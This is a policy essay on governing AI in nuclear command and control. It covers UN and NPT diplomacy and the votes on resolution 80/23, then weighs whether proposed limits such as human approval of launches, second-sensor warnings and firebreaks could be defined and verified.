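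## What can the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons do?

Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons. They can propose rules, ask nuclear-armed governments to explain themselves, and press those governments' allies to do the same, but they can't decide what software the other nine put into their warning centres. Most of them already support a rule on AI in nuclear command, which is easy for them because they have no such systems to change. Their votes therefore show how many states want the risk to fall, but not whether the nine would accept what they would have to give up under an agreement.

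### What resolution 80/23 asks for

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations lists six original sponsors: Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has banned nuclear weapons for its members since 2021 and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Mexico presented the draft and assured other governments that the resolution would create no new body and need no extra money, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated transcript.

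The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four main points:

- People must keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI.
- Nuclear-weapon states that haven't yet done so should publish policies that put this into practice, and that rule out systems which start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. They should also tell international forums about these policies, but only voluntarily and without harm to national security.
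- States should use existing disarmament bodies to work out common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that make a rival's conduct easier to read.
- The Assembly will put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, even when the Assembly "demands" something. The wording is still more ambitious than most of the nuclear-armed states' own promises. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima would allow software to send its alarms straight to a president, and it is hard to see how people could then be overseeing the whole system. The request for published policies also goes further than a general promise, because governments would have to say how they keep control.

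However, the text does not mention early-warning sensors, so a government could argue that they fall outside "command, control and communications". It also uses the term "nuclear-weapon states", which in the language of the NPT means only the P5, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could say that the request to publish does not apply to them.

### Why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

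Russia explained its vote in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The other reasons in the table come from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | The text was premature, since states have not agreed what "AI" or "human control" means; nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first, together with other questions of strategic stability |
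| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other P5 states' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out AI-related nuclear dangers beyond command systems, and ignored differences in how states run and disclose those systems |
| India | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None reported |

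The Western complaint is accurate. The resolution mentions opportunities from AI, but mainly for checking and carrying out disarmament. But Australia also wanted more on the benefits and still voted in favour, so the complaint alone doesn't seem to explain a vote against.

The three Western governments split over a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests that they object to UN texts on nuclear command but not to those on AI. The United States opposed both resolutions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation as fearing "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

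States have no agreed definitions, as Russia says, but the resolution asks them to develop common understandings, so the lack of definitions is a reason to start talking. Russia would prefer talks among the nuclear-armed states, but those states are not holding any on how to apply the principle, which weakens its case.

The subject was due back on the agenda in autumn 2026, but public reports don't show whether any state tabled a follow-up in the First Committee, or how a vote on one went. On 19 October, India's delegate told the committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This repeats India's February statement and is still narrower than the resolution on which India abstained.

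### How the AI wording left the NPT draft

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 gave the same governments another chance. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page first draft and cut it to eight pages over four revisions. Besides the reference to human control, the first draft proposed measures against the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces and against interference with command systems, two dangers that AI could make worse. By the fourth revision, all of this was gone. The United Nations reports that a milder passage on discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies remained.

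Public accounts of the conference do not name the governments that objected to the AI wording. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the P5 worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. They may have removed the reference to human control in the same way, since four of them had voted against resolution 80/23 less than six months earlier. The new phrase about benefits also matches what the Western three had said was missing from the resolution. Alternatively, Viet may have cut the reference to save time, since he wanted a short text with few phrases to argue over.

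The dispute over Iran that ended the conference had nothing to do with AI. The draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward. The two previous conferences also failed over regional disputes, in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and in 2022 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

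Agreement in May would therefore have produced a document that didn't mention human control. But outsiders did lose the time that the draft would have set aside at the next conference, in 2031, for members to discuss the P5's national reports with the five in person. Such reports can be useful. In 2026, the United States and Russia both used theirs to state their policies on human control.

### The ban treaty's members and the Rome Declaration

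The TPNW's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Twenty-six states that have signed but not ratified the treaty joined the 75 members, and another 46 states attended as observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report.

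In their declaration, the members warned that AI in nuclear command, control, communication and early-warning systems could increase the danger, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The declaration included early-warning systems, which resolution 80/23 had left out. But the nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting, and they reject the treaty.

More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, acting as private individuals, had asked for more in July, when they met at the Vatican and adopted the Rome Declaration. They called for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, as the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recounts. They also asked for more time for leaders to decide, better crisis communications, and "fail-safe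 reviews", in which a state checks whether its safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use still work.

The word "reckless" in the treaty proposal is difficult because every government would say that its own use of AI is careful. Negotiators would have to replace it with a list of forbidden uses, such as software that can send a launch order without a person's approval, and then find a way to check that nobody had built such software. Many nuclear-armed states might accept a ban this narrow, but it would not cover false warnings or bad advice. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), written after the meeting, similarly calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient".

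Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take a long time. He suggests that states begin with voluntary steps, such as exchanging their national principles on human control, which could later become the basis for a treaty. This order seems sensible, because governments that voted against a non-binding resolution are unlikely to sign a binding treaty soon.

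### Does risk reduction make nuclear weapons look acceptable?

Many supporters of disarmament distrust the idea of making nuclear weapons safer to keep. TPNW members declared in March 2025 that nuclear deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). Schelling's account of brinkmanship partly supports this claim, because a threat that leaves something to chance needs some real danger. If the claim is right, a government that relies on deterrence will accept only safety measures that do not weaken its threats.

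They also worry that a promise of human control can make it seem that there is a responsible way to use nuclear weapons, although a city would suffer just as much from an attack that a president had carefully considered. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejects the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

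A more practical complaint is that governments offer risk reduction in place of disarmament. In the First Committee in October 2025, South Africa's delegate said that a Japanese draft on nuclear disarmament gave the nuclear-weapon states "a free pass" to continue as they were. Austria's delegate said the step-by-step approach had been stuck at its first step for nearly two decades. The 2026 NPT draft fits this complaint because it lost commitments on disarmament and gained passages on dialogue.

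Nuclear-armed states and many of their allies reply that governments can agree only on small steps for now. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also submitted on behalf of Britain and the United States, endorses an incremental approach. Pakistan's delegate objected to debates that sidestep the security concerns of states that rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Gryazin, who supports the aims of the Rome Declaration, sees risk reduction as a way to lower the danger while disarmament talks are blocked, not as an alternative to them.

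The best argument for risk reduction is that refusing safer procedures would not bring disarmament any closer. A false alarm could start a war next year, long before any government gave up its arsenal. The P5 also probably did not need risk reduction as a cover for avoiding disarmament in 2026, since the negotiators dropped language on human control along with the disarmament commitments.

The critics' best reply is that measures to reduce nuclear risk may delay disarmament. Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, that states would otherwise disarm in 50 years, and that disarmament would end the risk. A measure that halves the yearly risk is worth having unless it delays disarmament by more than about 50 years, since 100 years at 0.5% carry about the same total risk as 50 years at 1%. But if a measure only cuts the yearly risk to 0.9%, a six-year delay cancels the gain.

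Whether risk reduction is worth a delay in disarmament should depend on the measure. Changes that make false alarms much less likely would justify a long delay, but a vague promise that changes nothing in a warning centre would justify none. Nobody has shown that risk reduction delays disarmament, and arsenals are now growing for other reasons.

The two camps are closer on AI than their speeches suggest. Austria and Mexico, among the strongest supporters of the TPNW, sponsored a resolution that asks for safer command systems. To keep it consistent with their views, they included statements that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament and that only eliminating the weapons gives an absolute guarantee. This language made it easier for supporters of disarmament to vote for the resolution, though it may have put off some nuclear-armed states.

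### What outsiders can change

Outsiders can't do much to change a state's gain from lower risk, *d* × *L*, or what it would give up under an agreement, *c*, but they can make refusing less attractive. Suppose an agreement would leave a state 0.5 units a year worse off, while refusing would leave it 1 unit worse off through criticism and strained relations. The state should sign. If the agreement would leave it 5 units worse off, the same criticism won't change its decision. Outside pressure should therefore work best on promises that require a state to give up little.

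RSIS argues that resolution 80/23 sets a standard that later talks can refer to, and that the P5 states that opposed it wanted to prevent this. That is a reasonable reading of their votes, since nobody could enforce the text. Moral pressure from outsiders can also affect related policies. Parke said the TPNW conference had influenced the nuclear powers, citing Britain's newly opened inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France's expanded compensation for test victims. The timing suggests a possible link, but both steps concern past tests and don't affect weapons in service.

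Non-nuclear states have enough votes to put AI on the General Assembly's agenda. They can then ask each nuclear-armed government the same questions, such as whether its promise of human control covers warning as well as launch, and publish the answers side by side, which would make any refusal to answer easy to see. This would suit the United States and Britain, which have already published a good deal, better than China or Israel.

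On the day of the AI vote, the Assembly also adopted a resolution supporting the TPNW, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. At least 36 of the 45 governments that opposed it did not oppose the AI resolution. Australia, a close American ally, voted for the AI resolution and urged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon states. Allies like Australia can privately ask the United States questions that it would ignore from Mexico. Allies that host warning radars could also ask what software does with the radar data.

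Allies of nuclear-armed states can also resist disarmament measures. In 2023 Belgium, Germany and Norway, all NATO members, observed a meeting of the TPNW's members. Japan Today's *Nuclear arms ban treaty confab warns of 'existential threat to humanity'* reports that the draft declaration opposed hosting another country's nuclear bombs, but the final text left out the explicit reference. The article doesn't say whether the observers had asked for the change.

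### A test ban that held and a weapons rule that stalled

At the NPT conference in May 2026, pressure from the majority worked on the issue of nuclear testing. The United States tried to remove language supporting the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Flatoff and Kimball report that the treaty's many supporters defeated the attempt. The final draft still included a statement that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the treaty and keep their national moratoriums on testing.

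The supporters had a strong position because, by October 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, including Britain and France, and a worldwide network of stations could detect explosions. But the conference never adopted the draft, and the treaty is still not in force. The norm against testing still has some effect. When the United States accused China of a secret test, China denied it and did not claim a right to test.

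Diplomatic pressure failed to produce rules in November 2026, at UN talks on weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. A year earlier, 164 governments had voted in the General Assembly for work towards negotiations on such weapons, with six against. By the time of the talks, about 100 countries agreed that rules were needed. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that the talks ended with a pledge to hold further discussions on possible rules within two years. The opponents had weapons programmes to protect, and they could block an agreement because the forum decides by consensus.

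The principle that people should decide on nuclear use is more like the test ban, because most nuclear-armed states say they already follow it. Limits on AI in early warning or strike planning would restrict software that the same governments want, so they are more like a rule on autonomous weapons. Even the principle lacks a clear definition of a breach and a way to detect one, both of which helped the test ban. States without nuclear weapons could start work on the definition without waiting for the nine nuclear-armed states.

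States without nuclear weapons could also negotiate a treaty on AI without the nuclear-armed states, as they did with the TPNW. France, India, Israel and Pakistan told the First Committee that the TPNW does not bind them, and they would presumably say the same of this one. Such a treaty would have little direct effect, because its members would have no nuclear command systems. But it could stop their companies and armed forces from supplying software or data for the uses it banned, which would matter more if some of the nuclear-armed states' allies joined.

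## Could limits on AI in nuclear command be defined and checked?

A limit on AI in nuclear command would need to be worded clearly enough that states agreed on what would count as breaking it. For some limits, each party would also need a way to check on the others, which is much harder with software than with missiles. But a state might keep certain limits without outside checks, because it would endanger itself by breaking them.

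### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Satellites can photograph missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port. A silo takes months or years to build, so a rival has time to notice a new one. Inspections and data exchanges under New START added to what each side could see for itself.

Satellites can't detect what software a warning centre runs. Inspectors might visit a launch centre at noon and find that its software requires a person's approval for every launch order. By one o'clock, the staff could load a version without that requirement, and nothing outside the building would look different.

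Inspectors who studied the code closely would also learn how to attack it. They might find a flaw that lets a hacker block a launch order, or see which sensor readings the software ignores. So even a state that is keeping its promise has a good reason to keep them out. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that other countries' nuclear weapons are under human control.

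AI could help inspectors too, for example by searching satellite images faster. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because the information that shows whether a rival is complying can also help in a war against it.

### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

Both sides in an arms race would be better off negotiating the same outcome without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is fear of secret cheating, which a state could remove by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse such inspections because a rival who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to gain a military advantage.

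One of their examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. By contrast, the great powers managed to limit the construction of large warships between the world wars, because spies could count the ships without inspections, but they failed to limit their armies or air forces.

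In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal has to meet two requirements. The chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to deter cheating, and the monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. The first requirement sets a minimum chance of detection and the second a maximum. A deal with inspections can survive only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If spies and satellites already provide the minimum, the parties don't need inspections.

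The minimum comes from comparing what a cheat expects to lose with what it expects to gain. A state has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is the value of success relative to being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses this reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees the result, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt. δ is the weight the state gives to the next period.

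The table uses invented numbers, with δ at 0.9, S at 20 and k at 2.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in one period (λ) | Gain from success (G) | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating (τ-min) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 61% |
| 20% | 50 | 24% |
| 20% | 30 | No monitoring needed |
| 40% | 50 | 81% |

Under this model, software in nuclear command looks hard to limit. Engineers can change it quickly, which raises λ and therefore the minimum. Warning and launch centres also hold some of a state's most valuable secrets, which lowers the maximum. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with the thing the parties want to limit. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military effect, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends this reasoning to technology with both civilian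 and military uses, which includes almost all AI.

The third row is more encouraging because even an agreement that nobody can monitor may survive if a state would gain little by cheating. Whether a limit on AI needs verification therefore depends partly on how much a state would want to break it.

The model assumes that the monitoring state can miss cheating but never sees false signs of it, which fits software poorly. A real intelligence agency might intercept an automatic test message and mistake it for an order that no person had approved. The historical evidence is also limited. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in all three settings they chose, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off matters, but not that it decided most of the other cases.

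### Why governments wait

States rarely agree to limit a technology before anyone has built it, although doing so could avoid some of these difficulties, because there would be no secrets to inspect and no programmes to close. Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so the leader can't tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, both sides usually have the technology or are about to, and a limit would mean giving something up.

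According to Canfil, early limits appeal only to a leader with the unusual foresight to suspect that the lead won't last. He supports this with a formal model, data on such agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and of systems for launching missiles from the deep sea.

This fits American policy on AI fairly well, since the Trump administration expects to stay ahead of China. If its officials came to think that China would catch up next year whatever the United States did, a limit would look better to them. But China keeps its military AI secret, so they might not learn this in time.

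### Writing "human control" into a treaty

A ban on "AI in nuclear command, control and communications" would mean different things in different countries. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, given to the Arms Control Association, Shanahan (2026) distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can affect both in different ways, so a treaty that protected only the exercise of authority would not limit AI in the supporting software.

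Few specialists want to ban AI from nuclear command entirely. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban unrealistic and suggests that China and the United States go through nuclear systems step by step, identify the risks at each step, and agree on red lines (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

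"Human control" also needs a definition. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the US and Chinese governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of automation.

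A usable definition would have to say which actions require a person, who that person may be, and what they must see before acting. For example, a treaty might forbid command centres from sending a launch order until an authorised officer has looked at the original sensor data and approved that particular order. Negotiators would have to specify which stage of processing counts as "original", because radars have filtered out clutter automatically for decades and no officer sees raw data.

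States would also have to choose whether to define a limit by technology or by function. A ban on launch orders from "machine learning" would have allowed the Soviet Perimeter system, which followed fixed rules. Banning any launch order that no person has approved would cover Perimeter, today's language models and future systems.

Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that trying to remove all ambiguity from international law can make the law harder to apply to new technologies. But wording can also be too loose, as the existing statements on human control show. The best compromise is probably a short rule about functions, with a technical annex that the parties can update.

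### No delegation of launch

The most widely supported limit would forbid any system that can order or carry out a nuclear launch without a positive act by an authorised person.

A rival would have trouble detecting a breach. The Soviet test of Perimeter in 1984 looked ordinary to US intelligence, and most details came out only when people who had worked on the system talked. A defector or a leak might again be the most likely source of evidence.

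Most states would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are especially unlikely to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose its leader in a first strike and has no submarines to retaliate with would give up more.

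The simplest way to evade a limit is to install an automatic system and leave it switched off until a crisis. Another is to put an officer in the chain whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on. A third is to approve a launch in advance and have software check whether the conditions for it are met. The treaty would need to require a person to approve each launch at the time.

Jiang (2026), published in May in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, suggests going further and banning nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms. Under his proposal, China and the United States would first keep such weapons out of places like the Taiwan Strait, then bring in other countries, and eventually negotiate a treaty. A drone is at least a physical object, but satellites can't see whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Negotiators would also have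 to explain why the ban covers drones but not cruise missiles, which have no crew either.

Shanahan objects that this limit addresses the less likely danger. He thinks the most serious risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and how fast they act, rather than from AI with authority over the weapons. Like the Lima statement, the ban would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning.

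### No AI as the sole source of a warning

The next limit, which addresses false warnings, would forbid officers to report an attack to the leadership based on an AI system alone. They would need confirmation from a second sensor that works on a different physical principle, and a person would have to compare the two.

Outsiders could hardly ever see a breach directly. They might get indirect evidence from a state's published procedures, its military exercises, or how its forces react to an event such as the launch of a research rocket. If a state raised its alert level after a launch that only one of its sensors could have detected, others would have grounds to ask why.

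Some states would give up much more than others. The United States already looks for two sources, so it would give up little. A state with no warning satellites and a few radars might have to buy new sensors or accept that it would sometimes get no warning in time. Losing a few minutes matters much less to a state that doesn't plan to launch on warning.

A state could get around the rule by fusing the data from both sensors and having one program interpret it. The rule should therefore require that the two readings reach a person separately. Officers might also stop checking the software after years in which it was right. A treaty can do little about that except require training in which the software is sometimes wrong.

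A state has a strong reason of its own to keep this limit, at least in peacetime, because it would suffer as much as anyone from a war that its own software started. In a crisis it would be more tempted to break the limit, because waiting for a second source might mean losing missiles.

### Automated firebreaks

A firebreak in military software would be an automatic halt that keeps one program's mistake from setting off another program's action, much as a cleared strip of forest keeps a fire from spreading. American stock exchanges use the same idea when they suspend trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the main share index.

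The limit would forbid any connection that would let software raise the nuclear alert level, or start an attack on a rival's network, without a pause for a person to look at what had happened. It should stop the kind of exchange Jiang describes, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what started it.

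Response speed could reveal a breach of the limits. If a state responds to an intrusion within a second, no person can have considered the response. But a state could hide its automation by adding a random delay, so a slow response would not prove that a person had considered it. A state could also set the trigger for the halt so high that it is never reached, or switch the halt off when a crisis begins.

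The main drawback is the delay, which matters more for states that have less time to decide. A two-minute pause would use about 8% of the 26 minutes that an American president might have left after an alert, but a third of the six minutes that an Indian or Pakistani leader might have. An enemy might also trigger a halt deliberately to paralyse the other side. A firebreak should therefore stop software from escalating but still let it close a hole in its own network or pass a warning to an officer.

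### No AI-initiated cyberattacks on nuclear command

Sisson proposes that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang proposes a similar red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

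A ban on AI-initiated attacks still allows attacks ordered by a person. In his May paper, Jiang wanted China and the United States to consider promising not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command at all, including by poisoning their data.

The narrower ban is almost impossible to check. A victim who discovers an intrusion may eventually work out which country was responsible, but the traces in the network won't show whether an officer or a program started it. The accused government can say that an officer approved the intrusion, which the rule would allow, or that nobody in the government was involved. An officer could also approve a campaign against "hostile networks" and let software pick the targets, so the rule would have to require approval for each target.

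A ban on all attacks is easier to judge, since any attack would break it. But it would be hard to separate from a ban on spying, and neither government is likely to give up spying.

The wider ban would also require states to give up much more. According to Jiang, the United States has long pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy for disabling enemy missiles before launch, partly through cyberattacks on command systems. Even the narrower ban conflicts with current US policy. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, quote the Trump administration's promise in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt" AI agents for both network defence and disruption.

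Still, a government has some reason to follow the narrower rule even without a treaty, because a program that entered a rival's launch network on its own could start a war the government didn't want.

### Off-limits targets in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have kept a promise of this general kind for more than three decades. In December 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the agreement came into force in 1991. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, even in years of serious crisis. Neither has the right to inspect the other's sites. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list, but the agreement survived.

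An agreement not to attack reactors works partly because a breach would be obvious. The attacker would also gain little in the war and might spread radioactive material across its own border. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, detection is nearly certain and the gain from cheating is small.

The agreement covers civilian and industrial sites more than military ones. It didn't stop India from striking air bases with probable nuclear roles in May 2025, because it doesn't require states to list such bases.

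Nuclear command systems are harder to protect in this way. An enemy could use a list of the networks that carry launch orders to locate them. Jiang points out that these networks may be widely spread and contain many civilian or dual-use parts. If a satellite carries both nuclear orders and ordinary military messages, putting it off limits also protects the ordinary messages, so a rival would have to give up a useful target in a conventional war.

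The parties could list categories instead of addresses. A paper from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, suggests identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Early-warning satellites and their ground stations would be a reasonable first category to protect, because each side benefits if the other can see that no missiles are coming. An attacker could still claim not to have known that a particular computer belonged to the category, and the victim might take months to find the intrusion. The South Asian agreement is therefore a better precedent for a promise about large, visible equipment than for one about networks.

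### Common testing standards

Another approach allows AI in warning and advice but forbids a state to use software that hasn't passed certain tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes such a framework for the United States alone. Testers would measure how often a model invents information under realistic conditions, watch how officers use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack it as an enemy might. The Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI would run the assessments with US Strategic Command. Jiang's list for the two countries overlaps with this one and adds software whose reasoning people can follow, parallel systems so that one failure doesn't disable the whole, and kill switches.

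Tests provide only limited evidence of how reliable software is. To be 95% confident that software raises a false alarm in fewer than one in 1,000 harmless events, testers need about 3,000 such events without a false alarm. For one in a million, they need about three million. Even then, the result may not hold in a crisis, or after engineers change the software.

A shared standard would cost each state money and cause delays. Publishing the test methods need not add much to that burden, but publishing the results could, since they would reveal the system's weaknesses. States could therefore agree on the tests, run them at home and report only that they had done so. Rivals would then have to trust the report, though a dishonest state could tune its software to the test, or test one version and use another.

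Such a standard could still help without verification, because states that test honestly get most of the benefit. A military with little experience of these systems would save years by starting from another military's list of known failures. Jiang also proposes that the two countries offer training and technical support to other nuclear-armed states, with China approaching Pakistan and the United States approaching India.

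### National fail-safe reviews

The fail-safe reviews that the Rome Declaration requested cover all of a state's safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, not only its AI. The United States conducted one from 1990 to 1992, under a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Congress ordered another in 2021. Jiang recommends that China and the United States each strengthen their reviews and share whatever lessons they can discuss openly.

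An agreement on reviews would require states to conduct them but would ban nothing. Other states could see only whether a government announced that it had completed its review. A government could evade the duty with a superficial review by officials who want to please their superiors. A review would take staff time and cause some embarrassment, and the government would have to pay to fix what the reviewers find. Reviewers with full access can examine AI much more closely than any foreign inspector could, and because they work for the state, their access doesn't expose it to attack.

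The weakness of such a review is that it does not reassure other states. If China announced that it had reviewed its warning software and found it sound, American planners would learn little about whether this was true.

### Which limits need outside checks?

The ratings below are judgements about the incentives of a typical nuclear-armed state, not measurements.

| Limit | What a secret breach would gain | Need for outside checks |
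|---|---|---|
| No delegation of launch | Little, unless the state fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Low for most states |
| No AI as sole source of warning | A few minutes in a crisis | Low in peacetime, higher for states that launch on warning |
| Automated firebreaks | Speed in a fast-moving conflict | High |
| No AI-initiated cyberattack on nuclear command | Speed and easier denial | High, but hardly possible |
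| No cyberattack of any kind on nuclear command | Possibly the ability to stop a launch | Very high |
| Common testing standards | Some money and time | Low, unless others rely on the results |
| Fail-safe reviews | Almost nothing | None |

Some Americans reject any limits without verification. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while American courts and agencies would make the United States comply. The point about American compliance is fair for any treaty with a closed state, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can confirm the claim about China's intentions. The argument is strongest for limits that a state could gain a real advantage by breaking. If China secretly let software launch its missiles, it would mainly increase the danger to itself, and the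 United States would gain nothing by copying it.

Rivals sometimes sign agreements with little monitoring. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, states that once relied on informal understandings may turn to such agreements when domestic politics makes the future uncertain. States that expect to be deceived choose intensive verification instead. Washington and Beijing already have an informal understanding about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but on most other subjects each expects the other to cheat.

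### Technical tools for checking software

Computer scientists have methods for proving claims about software without revealing the code. Most are familiar in commerce or research, but nobody appears to have tried them on a working nuclear command system.

The simplest way to check software is with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work out the contents from the fingerprint. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its approved launch software, and inspectors could later check that the program on a given machine matches it. The technique is mature, and software companies use it every day. It would detect software swapped after an inspection only if the machine kept proving which program it was running once the inspectors had left. A fingerprint can't show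 what the program does or whether a different program is running on another machine.

Special chips can report which software a machine is running, and cloud computing firms already offer this service. Using them to check an agreement would be difficult because China wouldn't put an American chip in its launch centres and the United States wouldn't trust a report from a Chinese one. Researchers have also broken the security of several commercial versions.

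A more ambitious method, the "zero-knowledge proof", lets one party prove a mathematical statement about a secret without revealing the secret. For example, it could prove that a hidden program gave the right answer on every item in an agreed test. This works for small AI models, but the calculations become very slow for large ones. The proof also shows only how the program did on the test.

Other proposals involve monitoring the large data centres where companies train the most advanced models. These centres are hard to hide because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Monitoring them might help to enforce a limit on frontier AI, but it could miss a program that classifies radar tracks, which might need only a few ordinary machines.

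Experience with warheads suggests that the work could take decades. Since the 1990s, specialists from several countries have built prototype instruments that measure a warhead and show only a yes or a no, so that inspectors can confirm what it is without learning its design. Governments still haven't made them a routine part of a nuclear treaty. Jiang admits that his own proposals "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances. The tools are probably good enough for demonstrations between specialists, but not for a treaty that a state would rely on for its survival.

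### Does AI change too fast for rules?

A rule on AI in nuclear command could be out of date before it came into force. New START took about a year to negotiate, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

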